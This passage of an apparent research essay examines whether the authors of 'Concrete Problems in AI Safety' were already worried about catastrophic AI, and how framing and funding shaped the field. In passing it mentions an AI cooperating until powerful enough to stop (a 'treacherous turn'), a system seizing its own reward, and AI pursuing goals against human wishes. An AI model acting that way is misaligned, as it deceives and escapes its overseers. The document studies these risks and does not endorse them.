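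The August report includes a remark by Amodei that comes close to an A. The staff were considering how nuclear deterrence could be upset if one country expected another to run its military strategy with advanced AI. A failure of deterrence would cause mass death. Amodei had suggested to the staff that upsetting the balance in this way might be "one of the most understudied and serious risks of advanced AI".

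Whether this counts depends on the rule about wording. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list on the blog *Slate Star Codex* of researchers who had spoken about the danger, used a more generous standard. Its entry on the computer scientist David McAllester relies partly on a newspaper's account of his beliefs. Amodei would probably qualify by that standard. But the sentence about deterrence is the staff's paraphrase, and it ranks one danger of AI against others without indicating how likely Amodei thought any of them were. Under the rule used here he remains a B, though he is the closest call of the six.

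Even if Amodei did qualify, the catastrophe he had in mind would result from governments using AI on purpose, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents. An author can fear one kind of disaster and write about another, so we can't infer from a general record of concern that a particular fear motivated a particular paper.

In the week the paper came out, Open Philanthropy published a short note recommending it, which disclosed that four of the six authors were its "friends and technical advisors" but didn't name them. Given the August 2015 report, Amodei and Steinhardt are presumably two of the four, which would leave the other two among Christiano, Olah, Schulman and Mané. The note narrowly misses the cut-off, but the relationships probably began before it, since people rarely become friends and technical advisors within a few weeks.

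### Christiano, Olah, Schulman and Mané

Christiano was associated with MIRI before the 2013 meeting, which he did not attend. When Karnofsky asked what Christiano was doing, Muehlhauser said he was developing some mathematics from a November 2012 workshop and had just given a talk on it at Harvard. Yudkowsky criticised Christiano's proposal for working out what people would want if they had much longer to think. Christiano was clearly working on MIRI's questions by then, which makes him at least a B.

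There are two hints of something stronger. On 27 January 2013 Christiano published a blog post, *Pressing ethical questions*, and an AI-generated abstract of it mentions human extinction and our replacement by machines with different values. The abstract is not Christiano's own statement, though, and he could have considered what extinction would mean without expecting AI to cause it. Taylor (2016) also cites a 2015 piece in which Christiano discussed whether methods for aligning AI with its designers' intentions would keep working as AI became more intelligent. If they did not, a large gap would open between what people could do safely with AI and what they could do efficiently. Christiano was evidently thinking about systems far beyond those of 2015, but such a gap is not in itself a catastrophe. He gets a B, though reading all his posts from 2013 to 2015 might well turn up grounds for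 an A.

Olah, Schulman and Mané get a C. Olah wrote Google's announcement of the paper, but that is part of the framing and can't be evidence of what he thought beforehand. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a later agenda for the field that Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote, argued that safety should be a leading priority in machine learning research. It came out five years too late to count, but a careless coder could easily take it as evidence of their views before 2016, especially since the two papers cover some of the same problems.

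These three Cs deserve little weight because they do not come from a systematic search of the three authors' blogs, forum comments and talks. They leave the question open, and a C does not mean that an author was unworried.

### The count

| Author | Strongest dated trace | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | Wrote in June 2015 that people might lose influence over their future | A |
| Amodei | Debated AI risk at MIRI in October 2013; advised Open Philanthropy by August 2015 | B |
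| Christiano | Worked on MIRI's mathematical problems from about November 2012 | B |
| Olah | None found | C |
| Schulman | None found | C |
| Mané | None found | C |

The strict count is one author out of six, or two if Amodei's reported remark is admissible. The loose count is three.

Open Philanthropy's note raises the loose count, but we can't tell from it whom to add. If Christiano was one of its four advisors, then one of Olah, Schulman and Mané was too, and the total is four. If he was not, two of those three were, and the total is five. Both totals treat advising Open Philanthropy as an association with people devoted to catastrophic AI risk. That is reasonable for Amodei and Steinhardt, whom the staff consulted about that risk, but less secure for the two unnamed advisors, whom it may have consulted about something else.

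Between one and five of the six first authors had a relevant record, depending on the rule for what counts. That supports a modest version of the claim about founders. At least one of them had argued in public that AI might escape human control, and at least two others had spent time with people who thought mainly about that risk.

### How the count could be wrong

The loose count treats an association as a belief. The 2013 meeting shows why that is risky, since two of the visitors spent much of the day explaining why they found Yudkowsky's scenarios implausible. Open Philanthropy's staff had the same trouble interpreting signatures on the 2015 open letter.

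If four of the six authors left a trace under the loose rule, correcting for missing and misleading traces gives estimates from two to six concerned authors, depending on the assumptions. If every concerned author left a trace and no unconcerned author did, four were concerned. If only two thirds of concerned people leave a trace, and there are no false alarms, all six were. But if every concerned author left a trace, and half of the unconcerned researchers in that social circle would have had such an association anyway through their friends, two concerned authors are enough to make the expected number of traces four. Nobody knows which of these assumptions is nearest the truth.

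A lack of earlier writing is equally hard to interpret. Steinhardt often wrote essays, and his web page lists some on statistics alongside the one on AI. A colleague who was just as worried but disliked writing essays would be classed as a B or a C. The six must also have shared many of their thoughts in unpublished conversations, such as Amodei's and Steinhardt's many talks with Open Philanthropy. More evidence is lost when posts are deleted or blogs go offline. All of this makes the count too low, probably especially for authors who stayed obscure, because people search harder through the old writing of those who later become famous.

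Amodei's own account shows how much can depend on a single document. In an August 2016 interview for the Future of Life Institute (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*), he explained how he became interested in AI safety. He had noticed that speech recognisers did well on clear American speech and badly on accents or background noise, and Google's photo software had labelled black people as gorillas. He then became interested in systems that act on the physical world, where mistakes could do more harm. He had also known of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work for a while and found it "quite thought provoking", but he thought researchers should for now stick to the kinds of system people were actually building.

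Amodei's answer didn't mention that he had argued with Yudkowsky in person almost three years earlier. Without the MIRI transcript, a coder would probably have concluded that ordinary engineering failures led him to the subject. That could be true, since he was sceptical in 2013 and a speech recogniser's failures may have done more than Yudkowsky to persuade him that safety research was worth his time. But the transcript shows that he had met the argument about catastrophe first.

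In the same interview Amodei said that the authors had found they shared "the same general perspective and vision on the paper". But they had written the paper so that people could agree with it whatever they thought about superintelligence, so presumably they could agree on it themselves while differing about superintelligence. Their agreement is therefore a weak reason for extending Steinhardt's A to the other five.

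### From authors to readers

The six supplied the engineering framing, so their earlier views can show who built the field but not whether the framing converted anyone. Even if all six had feared extinction for years, the framing might still have converted every later reader.

A sample of readers would need a selection rule that ignores what they came to believe. It could include everyone whose first paper on one of the five problems appeared between mid-2016 and the end of 2018 and cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The sample must keep people who wrote one such paper and then went back to other work, such as speech recognition. Each person also needs their own cut-off, set at the date they first encountered the framing, because a 2017 blog post is evidence of prior concern for someone who read the paper in 2018 but not for someone who read it the week it appeared.

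The coding would need a fourth category, for people who had explicitly said they were not worried. It would have been little use for the six, but a blank record can't show that a supposed convert started out unworried. An interview in which a researcher dismisses the whole subject is much better evidence. Coders should classify these early records without knowing what the person thinks now, because it is easy to read worry into the old posts of someone who later signed a statement about extinction. They would then judge the person's later view by the same standard, and code similar researchers who never took up the five problems in the same way.

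Private answers would be better still, because they can reveal concern that researchers never blogged about. The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues ran for eight weeks, mostly before the paper appeared. If the survey team could confidentially match the answers to later publications, it would have a baseline for any respondents who went on to work on safety, though probably only a few dozen people at most.

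*Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017) describes a blogger's conversations with machine learning researchers that summer. His impression was that most of them considered human-level AI too distant to work on, and thought the approach of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was good machine learning that did nothing extra about superintelligence. The concluding post, *Superintelligence Risk Project*, adds that those who had heard of catastrophic risk from AI associated it with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI, and were mostly unimpressed by that kind of theoretical work. These are one person's impressions from a modest number of conversations. But if they are roughly right, many early readers accepted the engineering without adopting the concern about catastrophe, and a sample with few such people would be unrepresentative.

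## Evidence that the framing was chosen to win support

Strategic use means choosing a framing because it will win support, whether or not the speaker also believes it. An author's fear of a catastrophe before 2016 does not establish strategic use, since the author might have written about cleaning robots simply because researchers could study such systems. Establishing it requires separate records in which people discuss how to present the subject and give their reasons.

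It also matters how much the speaker leaves out. Any lecturer picks the most persuasive of several true reasons. A speaker goes further by leaving out the reason they care about most because the audience would scoff at it, and pretending not to be worried would be deception. A critic who says the founders hid their real views could mean any of these three things, and the mildest is by far the easiest to document.

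### The January 2014 conversation

Steinhardt discussed MIRI's strategy with Muehlhauser on 21 January 2014, three months after the larger meeting on the same subject. Three weeks later, MIRI published a six-page edited and paraphrased version of the recording on its website (MIRI, 2014), so the wording may not be the speakers' own.

Steinhardt thought MIRI's difficulty with other researchers was largely about culture and communication. To motivate AI safety, he would point to "bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems", add that people were relying more and more on autonomous systems, and conclude that someone had to work out how to avoid unacceptable software errors. He made this argument, which is more or less the engineering framing, nearly two and a half years before the paper he co-wrote. Muehlhauser had already drafted a similar pitch, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", which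 he expected most researchers to find more compelling than an argument that self-improving superintelligence was coming. Steinhardt replied, "that's the shift in framing I'd recommend".

This is a mild form of strategic use. Two people who thought long-term safety important compared two ways of presenting it and preferred the one that would persuade more researchers. But they were discussing how MIRI should communicate, and only Steinhardt went on to co-write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so the conversation doesn't show why the other five authors wrote as they did.

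Muehlhauser also reported that some people disliked his draft because they thought it would lead researchers to work on things that were "barely valuable at all". He considered the approach worthwhile anyway, but MIRI's workshops had given him a related worry. Participants who treated a problem as an interesting logic puzzle, without asking how an AI would use the answer, could spend all day on something close to MIRI's interests and produce nothing MIRI could use. By far the most new progress had come from people explicitly thinking about Friendly AI, MIRI's name for advanced AI with goals that are good for humanity. He was therefore "still left with the problem of getting people to care".

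If Muehlhauser was right, the engineering framing could bring researchers in, but someone would still have to convert them before they contributed much. Steinhardt thought this depended on the topic. He expected less of a problem with program synthesis, in which software writes other software to meet a specification, because more researchers could see how it related to safety. Most could not see the relevance of decision theory, and Steinhardt himself doubted that it had any. Muehlhauser's evidence came from workshops on abstract mathematics, so it may not apply to machine learning, where the connection between a misbehaving robot and safety is obvious.

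At the October 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser had described a more deliberate way to lead people from technical problems to wider concerns. According to MIRI's transcript, he had found that technical research attracted very clever people more easily than strategy research did, and drew more interest from academics. He wanted those people to think about strategy too, so he was starting a reading group on a nearly complete draft of *Superintelligence* and getting some of the workshop participants to join.

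The attraction in this case was mathematics, not accident prevention, but the order of events is the one a conversion would require. It would also be hard to say how much the mathematics contributed to such a conversion, because a participant could have come for the mathematics and then become worried because of the explicit argument about superintelligence in Bostrom's draft.

### The co-founders' recollection

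The most direct evidence about the 2016 paper comes from *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation from 2023 or later in which Anthropic's co-founders discuss how the paper came about. Amodei, Olah and several colleagues founded the AI company after leaving OpenAI. The unofficial transcript does not name the speakers, so readers have to infer who is talking from what they say.

One speaker, evidently Amodei, recalls deciding with "Chris" to write down some open problems. He wanted to ground AI safety in the machine learning of the time, because people usually discussed it in an abstruse way. The next speaker, presumably Olah, calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". Many people did not take safety seriously, so the aim was to collect problems that people would agree were reasonable, often ones already in the literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions.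 This speaker talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper, and now thinks that it didn't really pick the right problems but values it as a "consensus-building exercise".

At least one person closely involved remembers choosing problems partly because people would accept them, and authors partly because people would believe them. That would help explain why a paper without experiments had six authors from four institutions. But the same person wanted researchers to take "safety" seriously, and "safety" could mean preventing accidents, catastrophe or both. Some of the canvassing may also have been a routine effort to get colleagues' agreement, since the paper would carry Google's name.

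The two recollections are compatible, since one author may have wanted to make the subject concrete while another wanted to build a consensus. The other four may have had reasons of their own. Both people were recalling events from at least seven years earlier, and had since founded a company that presents itself as unusually serious about safety. They may remember more of a plan than there was, although the remark about procrastination does not make them look farsighted.

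Later in the conversation someone recalls that in 2014 "there were just some things you couldn't say". The co-founders were discussing ambitious ideas in general, and the taboo discouraged hopeful predictions as well as fearful ones, so the remark doesn't show that researchers were hiding a fear of extinction. A speaker who had come from physics had just said that the "AI winter", a period when funding and interest dried up, had left AI researchers damaged and wary of any grand vision. This speaker did connect the wariness to safety, because people have to believe that AI could become powerful before they worry about powerful AI.

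According to the same conversation, that mentality lasted until about 2022. If so, a machine learning researcher's silence before then is weak evidence that they were unworried. The share of prior concern that left a dated trace (s in the earlier arithmetic) would be low for those years, so a count based on traces would overstate the number of converts.

### What the technical agendas left out

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda openly about human extinction, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. The words "at length" are needed because the research priorities of 2015 had included a short argument that people might lose control of AI.

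Authors could evidently leave a long discussion of extinction out of a technical agenda without hiding their fears. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, one of the earlier agendas that Critch and Krueger review, has no such discussion. It came from MIRI, which had been open about its fears.

Critch and Krueger suggest four possible reasons for the gap. Human survival involves so many people, present and future, that a single researcher can hardly take it on as an objective. Computer scientists did not customarily write about the harm their work might do. Most of the relevant research also applies to smaller problems, which make more concrete examples. Finally, journalists' heavy use of science fiction in covering the subject put some academics off. Only the last reason involves avoiding the topic because of its reputation. The preference for concrete examples is an innocent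 explanation, and it matches what Amodei apparently remembers about the 2016 paper.

Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of a later agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, explained its framing in a 2021 comment in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on making AI do what people intend. He and his co-authors had written for machine learning researchers in general. "To prevent alienating readers", they avoided phrases such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). To avoid needless dismissal, they also "kept x-risks implicit", only hinting at existential risks, or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe".

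Hendrycks then went through the paper's research problems one by one for the newsletter's readers and explained how each related to existential risk, which the paper had mostly left out. Research on making models honest, for example, could help to prevent a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating. He would have enjoyed discussing at length how anomaly detection, which spots unusual inputs or behaviour, could reduce existential risk. A coder who classified the paper by its wording alone would therefore underestimate how worried its lead author was.

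Hendrycks's comment is the clearest record of strategic use of the framing. He explained his own choice in the year he made it, and said what he had left out and why. But he was not an author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which came out five years earlier. Although that paper and his share two authors, his comment is not evidence that the 2016 paper was framed for the same reasons.

He also wrote in his comment that he would win researchers over with "interesting problems" rather than "alignment philosophy arguments", and would try to make safety work a source of prestige. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and thought progress would come from many small improvements, too many for "a few card-carrying x-risk researchers with the purest intentions" to produce. He urged the existing community to welcome excellent people who had no interest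 in effective altruism.

Hendrycks and Muehlhauser disagreed about whether the framing needed to convert anyone. Muehlhauser had found that people who ignored the long-term purpose contributed little to it. Hendrycks thought they could contribute a great deal, in which case the framing could fully succeed without changing anyone's mind about extinction. He also predicted, without offering evidence, that getting researchers to reduce existing risks first would make it easier to get them to reduce unfamiliar ones. This might involve conversion, or researchers used to safety work might just do more of it when asked.

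### Private messages from *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, made many of the founders' private emails public. Emails like these could show that people discussed catastrophe among themselves while they talked to other researchers about accidents.

One email comes fairly close to showing that the framing was chosen to win support. *Steve Jobs and hiring* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces a message of 2 January 2016 from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about an article on the dangers of publishing AI research. The article considered a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves very suddenly. Sutskever summarised its argument that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easier for someone unscrupulous to build the unsafe kind. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building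 AI, but sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup", with Altman and Brockman copied in.

In this email, a founder privately justifies a public policy by its value for recruitment, with a possible disaster in mind. The policy was openness rather than the engineering framing, so the email is only an analogy. Brockman was on the reply, so he had probably seen an argument about hard takeoff when, less than six months later, he co-wrote the announcement that presented safety as preventing accidents. We can't tell from this whether he accepted the argument.

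Other emails show concern with little sign of secrecy. In May 2015, according to the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that he had been thinking a lot about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that it almost certainly could not. That November, in an email that OpenAI later published, he proposed requiring board approval to release any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". He planned to refer to this rule in researchers' employment contracts, which suggests that he was not trying to hide the concern from them.

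The trial was a less promising source than the emails. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) reports that Musk spent his first two days of testimony repeating his fear that AI could kill everyone. On the third day the judge ruled that catastrophe and extinction were outside the scope of the case. After that, lawyers had little reason to ask witnesses what they had privately feared in 2015, so a lack of testimony about those fears would mean little.

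### The case for sincere common ground

Steinhardt rejected parts of MIRI's argument, so he was not recommending the engineering framing as a disguise for it. In the January conversation he disagreed with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and he was unconvinced that people needed to prove AI systems safe. He thought one could make the basic case for safety research without such claims, and he offered himself as proof, since he did not accept them all but still considered the problem "really important".

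The framing also matched his view of how to do the research. He preferred to think of a sliding scale, from the systems of 2014 to those of a few decades later, and to solve the easier problems first. He admitted that work on the easier problems might be entirely different in character from work on the harder ones. But a researcher with this view would start with present-day systems even if nobody needed persuading.

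Amodei's record supports the same conclusion. When he doubted Yudkowsky's scenarios in October 2013, he was talking to people who would have welcomed hearing that he shared their fears. Even if he was hiding such fears from sceptical colleagues, he had no obvious reason to hide them there. According to MIRI (2014), he and Karnofsky also thought it "relatively easy" to get people to rally behind safety issues. Karnofsky preferred to convince AI researchers that Friendly AI was "a real concern" and that failing to achieve it would be dangerous, and people who expect such a frank argument to work have little motive to conceal it.

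They may have become less optimistic by 2016. In January 2014, AI researchers were already telling Muehlhauser that human-level AI was 300 years away, and they didn't want to spend time on the arguments. Still, Steinhardt wrote about the loss of human control in his June 2015 essay for other researchers, so he was apparently willing to be frank with the audience that the engineering framing was supposed to reassure.

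Steinhardt seems to have believed the engineering case and also recommended it because it would persuade people. Hendrycks believed his engineering case too, but because of how readers would react, he left out a reason that mattered to him. The evidence supports the view that the 2016 paper was deliberately framed to win agreement. None of these records shows its authors agreeing to conceal a fear of catastrophe.

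### When hidden concern becomes safe to voice

Researchers who had kept quiet about their fears would look like converts once they spoke up. The economist Timur Kuran studied the same problem in politics. He used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's private preferences in public because of social pressure. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses the idea to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone, including many of the revolutionaries. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini privately expected the Shah to survive, and the Shah fell the following January.

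In Kuran's model each person balances the social rewards of a public position against the discomfort of misrepresenting their own. Applied to AI researchers, it predicts that someone will voice worry about catastrophe when:

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here x is the strength of the person's private worry, from 0 to 1, and S is the share of colleagues, weighted by influence, whom the person expects to voice worry. F is the social reward for voicing worry and f is the social reward for dismissing it. Each grows with the number of people on that side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which increases as the person's public position gets closer to their private one. When S is near zero, even a researcher with an x of 0.9 may publicly dismiss the worry. If S rises far enough, the same researcher voices worry publicly, with x still at 0.9.

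A small change can then have a large effect. Suppose ten researchers are all privately worried. Two will speak up once one other person has, and the remaining eight need two, three, four and so on up to nine others to speak first. Nobody speaks, because nobody will go first. Then one of the first two gets a secure job and speaks anyway. The other follows, which is enough for the third, and soon all ten have spoken. An observer who relied on public statements would count ten conversions, even though nobody's private view had changed.

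Kuran thought the French and Iranian revolutions began largely because governments had relaxed their repression. If the engineering framing made safety a respectable subject, it could have worked in a similar way. He also distinguished three things revolutionary leaders do: they show that the opposition is larger than it looks, make joining it more rewarding, and change what people privately want. Finding credible authors at several institutions resembles the first, and Hendrycks's plan to make safety work prestigious would do the second, but conversion requires the third, a change in private views.

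The comparison with revolutions has limits. In Kuran's simplified model, everyone must support one side or the other, but a researcher can usually say nothing, which is easier than lying. Some researchers may also have hidden doubts in the opposite direction. In January 2014 Muehlhauser described AI scientists who expected transformative AI within 50 years and wrote as though making it safe would be fairly straightforward. He couldn't tell whether they believed this or wrote it for the sake of their funding and status. Steinhardt suggested that they might not be used to thinking about how things could go wrong.

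Kuran's theory also predicts the opposite mistake, in which an observer counts a convert as already concerned. After a revolution succeeds, people have reason to exaggerate how early they supported it, and many "turn the clock back on when they lost faith in the old order". Similarly, a researcher who became worried in 2019 may say in 2024 that they had always been worried. The co-founders' memories of 2016 are open to this doubt, but the January 2014 conversation is not, because MIRI published it when having worried about AI early brought little academic prestige.

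The model treats private views as fixed, but real ones may change when other people speak. In the Anthropic conversation, one co-founder describes having had a suspicion that went against the consensus and thinking "what do I know?" The remark is about backing unpopular ideas in general, but a researcher could feel the same about catastrophe, half-believing in the risk but distrusting that belief because respected colleagues seem to disagree. The belief may become firm when those colleagues admit that they are worried too. A wave of public statements can therefore reveal old concern in some people and create new concern in others. Asking the same researchers confidentially about their views before and after the wave could help to separate the two, because privately reported concern should rise noticeably only if it is new.

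## What funding records show

Funders usually publish each grant's recipient, amount and date, so grants are among the best-dated records of who entered AI safety. Many funders also explain why they wanted the work done, but they seldom publish the applications, in which researchers give their own reasons for doing it.

Even an application would be doubtful evidence of its writer's beliefs, because the writer wanted the money. OpenAI told applicants to one of its grant schemes that they would stand out if they could crisply explain what they planned to do and "why it matters for AGI alignment". The application form for Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* asked how applicants' interests and plans aligned with the funder's goals. Applicants have reason to stress catastrophe when they write to a worried funder, just as some founders of the field stressed ordinary engineering when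 they addressed researchers.

An award shows what the funder hoped for and the date by which a researcher had agreed to work on a topic. Evidence of the researcher's own motive usually has to come from other sources.

### The 2015 grant round

The 2015 open letter quickly led Elon Musk to give the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk took the signatures as a sign of wide agreement, although signing committed a researcher to very little. The letter's mild wording therefore probably helped raise the money, whether or not it changed anyone's beliefs.

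About 300 teams applied for a total of roughly $100 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015). The institute invited about a quarter of them to write full proposals. Musk's gift supplied $6 million for this round, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 when its staff saw that promising proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The panel chose 37 projects.

The funded projects were as mixed in subject as the research priorities published with the letter. One project, at MIRI, was about how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Others dealt with the economic effects of AI, human control of autonomous weapons, and robots that explain their decisions. Kumar quotes three grantees, who talked about transparency, a gap in research funding, and AI systems that meet situations their designers never thought of. None of them mentioned a catastrophe.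 A grant from this round is therefore only slightly better evidence of prior concern than a signature on the letter.

Amodei, who later co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy's staff had the impression that the ten would not have got through without him. So he was already influencing who received money to work on AI safety about a year before the paper appeared.

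Open Philanthropy reviewed the projects after a year and a half, by which time the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The review did not report whether any grantee had become more worried about AI, but it did identify two groups who were unlikely to be converts. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations within effective altruism who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. The staff had also become more concerned about applicants who describe a project as safety research and then carry on with whatever they were doing before.

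The grant round may have had effects beyond its grantees. A programme director at the US National Science Foundation contacted Stuart Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the grant round contributed to this. If public funders adopt the engineering framing, researchers can come across it without meeting anyone from effective altruism. Those researchers would be a much better test of conversion than the 2015 grantees.

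### Paying for a field to grow

In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority. Holden Karnofsky, one of the visitors at MIRI's 2013 meeting, gave its reasons in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. By transformative AI he meant AI that would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expected the results to be good on the whole, but thought that misuse or a major accident could cause a global catastrophe. He considered a catastrophic accident likely enough to matter a great deal given the stakes, though not very likely.

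Karnofsky had long believed that the problem was important and neglected, but he held back because he doubted that anyone could do useful work on it so early. He changed his mind partly because he had come to think transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and partly through conversations about open technical problems, such as how to stop a learning system from seizing control of its own reward. In this documented case, concrete research problems helped persuade someone who was already worried about the danger that the work was worth starting.

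Karnofsky also valued the technical problems as a way of gathering people. Research on them could "help to build up the community of people who will eventually work" on longer-term risks, which he thought would be difficult without concrete challenges to offer. His plans included "pipeline building", which meant fellowships and other programmes to produce more people who knew machine learning thoroughly and were "deeply versed" in the risks. This is the mildest form of strategic use, since he published the plan and evidently thought the research useful in itself. The plan required recruits to learn about the risks as well as do the engineering.

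Before publishing, Open Philanthropy's staff asked 35 machine learning researchers for confidential conversations and spoke with 25 of them. They made a particular effort to reach sceptics, but met fewer strong ones than they had expected. Most of the researchers had spent little time on the subject but seemed generally supportive of the funder's views and goals. A few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, and those who did talk may have been polite because Open Philanthropy had money to give. If the staff kept notes, they would be a rare private record of what researchers thought a few months before they encountered the engineering framing in its purest form.

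Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the 2015 research priorities, ran the programme. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, explained that nobody can run several experiments on the long-term future of civilisation to find out what helps, so Open Philanthropy would track the growth of the field, which it could measure. Growth is a sensible measure for a funder who wants more research, but it can't show how many newcomers are converts.

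Dewey reported that researchers had been easier to interest than expected. After a workshop for grantees and possible grantees, he thought that people had "quickly jumped on board with these problems", exploring ideas close to their earlier research from a new angle. It had also been easier than expected to find topics that researchers could study productively and that Open Philanthropy considered important. In Snow and colleagues' terms, this sounds like bridging or extension. A researcher can work on such topics without changing their opinion about extinction.

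By the time of Dewey's talk, Open Philanthropy had made a large grant to Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues in Montreal. The grant came after early 2015, when Bengio was unalarmed, and before July 2023, by which time he was publicly alarmed. This timing fits the possibility that the money, the research or the new colleagues played some part in the change. It fits equally well with none of them mattering, because six years of rapid progress in AI separate the grant from his warning.

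### The AI Fellowship

The Open Phil AI Fellowship was the closest Karnofsky's plan came to producing a pipeline in academic machine learning. It supported doctoral students for up to five years. According to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), each fellow received a stipend of $40,000 a year, tuition fees and $10,000 for research costs. The five classes from 2018 to 2022 cost about $9 million.

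Open Philanthropy published a short biography of each fellow, usually describing their research. The last column of this table shows how many biographies contain some form of the words "safe" or "align", a crude test of whether the student was already working on AI safety.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Approximate cost | Biographies that mention safety or alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | over 180 | $1.2 million | 1 |
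| 2019 | 8 | over 175 | $2.3 million | 2 |
| 2020 | 10 | over 380 | $2.3 million | 1 |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1.3 million | 1 |
| 2022 | 11 | no figure | $1.8 million | 8 |

The introduction to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) lists four fellows and $1 million, but five biographies follow it. Good Ventures, the foundation that helped to create Open Philanthropy, reports five fellows and $1.3 million, which is probably right.

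Reviewers rejected at least 95% of applicants in each of the four years for which figures are available, so their criteria matter a great deal. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018), they looked for a strong academic record, technical skill, careful thinking and a desire to put AI's "long-term, large-scale impacts" at the centre of one's research. Reviewers used the same four criteria for every later class. If former fellows worry about catastrophe more than other machine learning researchers do, the difference therefore at least partly reflects whom the reviewers selected.

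Suppose that 400 students apply for a fellowship and 100 of them are already seriously worried. If reviewers are three times as likely to choose a worried student as an unworried one, half the fellows will be worried on their first day, compared with a quarter of the applicants. The applicants are probably also more worried than other students, since the fellowship would appeal to people who already think about the long term. A comparison between fellows and machine learning students in general would therefore include the effects of two rounds of selection that took place before the fellowship could influence anyone.

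People can be interested in AI's large-scale impacts without fearing them, though. Jared Quincy Davis, in the 2021 class, was motivated by AI's potential to speed up technological progress. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) includes Aidan Gomez, who was working on scaling neural networks towards trillions of parameters. Noam Brown, a fellow in 2018, had created the first program to beat top human players at no-limit poker. All three could have met the last criterion without worrying about extinction.

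A comment by someone who worked on the programme supports this reading. Catherine, who gave only a first name but was presumably Catherine Olsson, a grant investigator for the 2020 class, objected when a forum user called the fellows early-career AI safety researchers, and wrote that most of them were not. The biographies from the first four classes are consistent with her comment, as only 5 out of 30 mention safety or alignment. In the 2022 class, 8 out of 11 do. Either the fellowship had begun to attract and choose people already in the field, or "alignment" had become a more common word for work that students would earlier have called something else. Counting these words also misclassifies some fellows. It misses Adam Gleave, who studied how to check the goals that a learning system has picked up, and includes a student who wanted to align machine reasoning with human reasoning.

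The records are clearer for five of the 2022 fellows. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) identifies them as joint winners of a Vitalik Buterin fellowship, for which the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost. The institute runs those fellowships to build a research community in what it openly calls "AI existential safety". A student who applies under that heading has at least accepted the label, so these five would be poor candidates for later conversion.

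Applicants also read different descriptions of what AI might do. On a page of suggested topics, Open Philanthropy described technical problems much like those of 2016, such as systems that fail in situations unlike their training. But it first explained that AI might become far more capable than any group of people within a few decades, and gave the dangers in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as one example of what could follow. A student who became worried after reading the page might have been responding to that explicit argument. Others saw a much milder version. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal 2021), a notice to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list, mentioned long-term, large-scale impacts without suggesting that they might be bad.

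Dan Hendrycks's case shows how little an award date can establish about when a researcher became concerned about safety. He was already working in the field when he became a fellow in 2020. Open Philanthropy's biography of him on his selection described research on "the components necessary for safe AI", and one of his two supervisors was Jacob Steinhardt. A year later he wrote candidly about existential risk in the Alignment Newsletter, which could look like a conversion during the fellowship, but any conversion would have to be dated from something before the award.

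### Recent calls to newcomers

Funders have since tried to reach people outside the field. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered roughly $40 million for technical research in 21 areas. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) encouraged applications both from experts and from people who had "barely thought about" the topics, and the first step was a statement of only 300 words.

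In its call for proposals, the funder advised people new to AI safety to begin with its motivations, which included the fear that AI systems might develop goals of their own and pursue them against human wishes. Established researchers with definite interests could start from the list of technical topics. The order recommended to newcomers reversed that of the engineering framing, so anyone converted by reading the call in that order met the alarming argument first. Staff might later ask applicants to connect their proposals to those motivations. The answers would be dated and in the applicants' own words, but the applicants would have just read what the funder wanted to hear.

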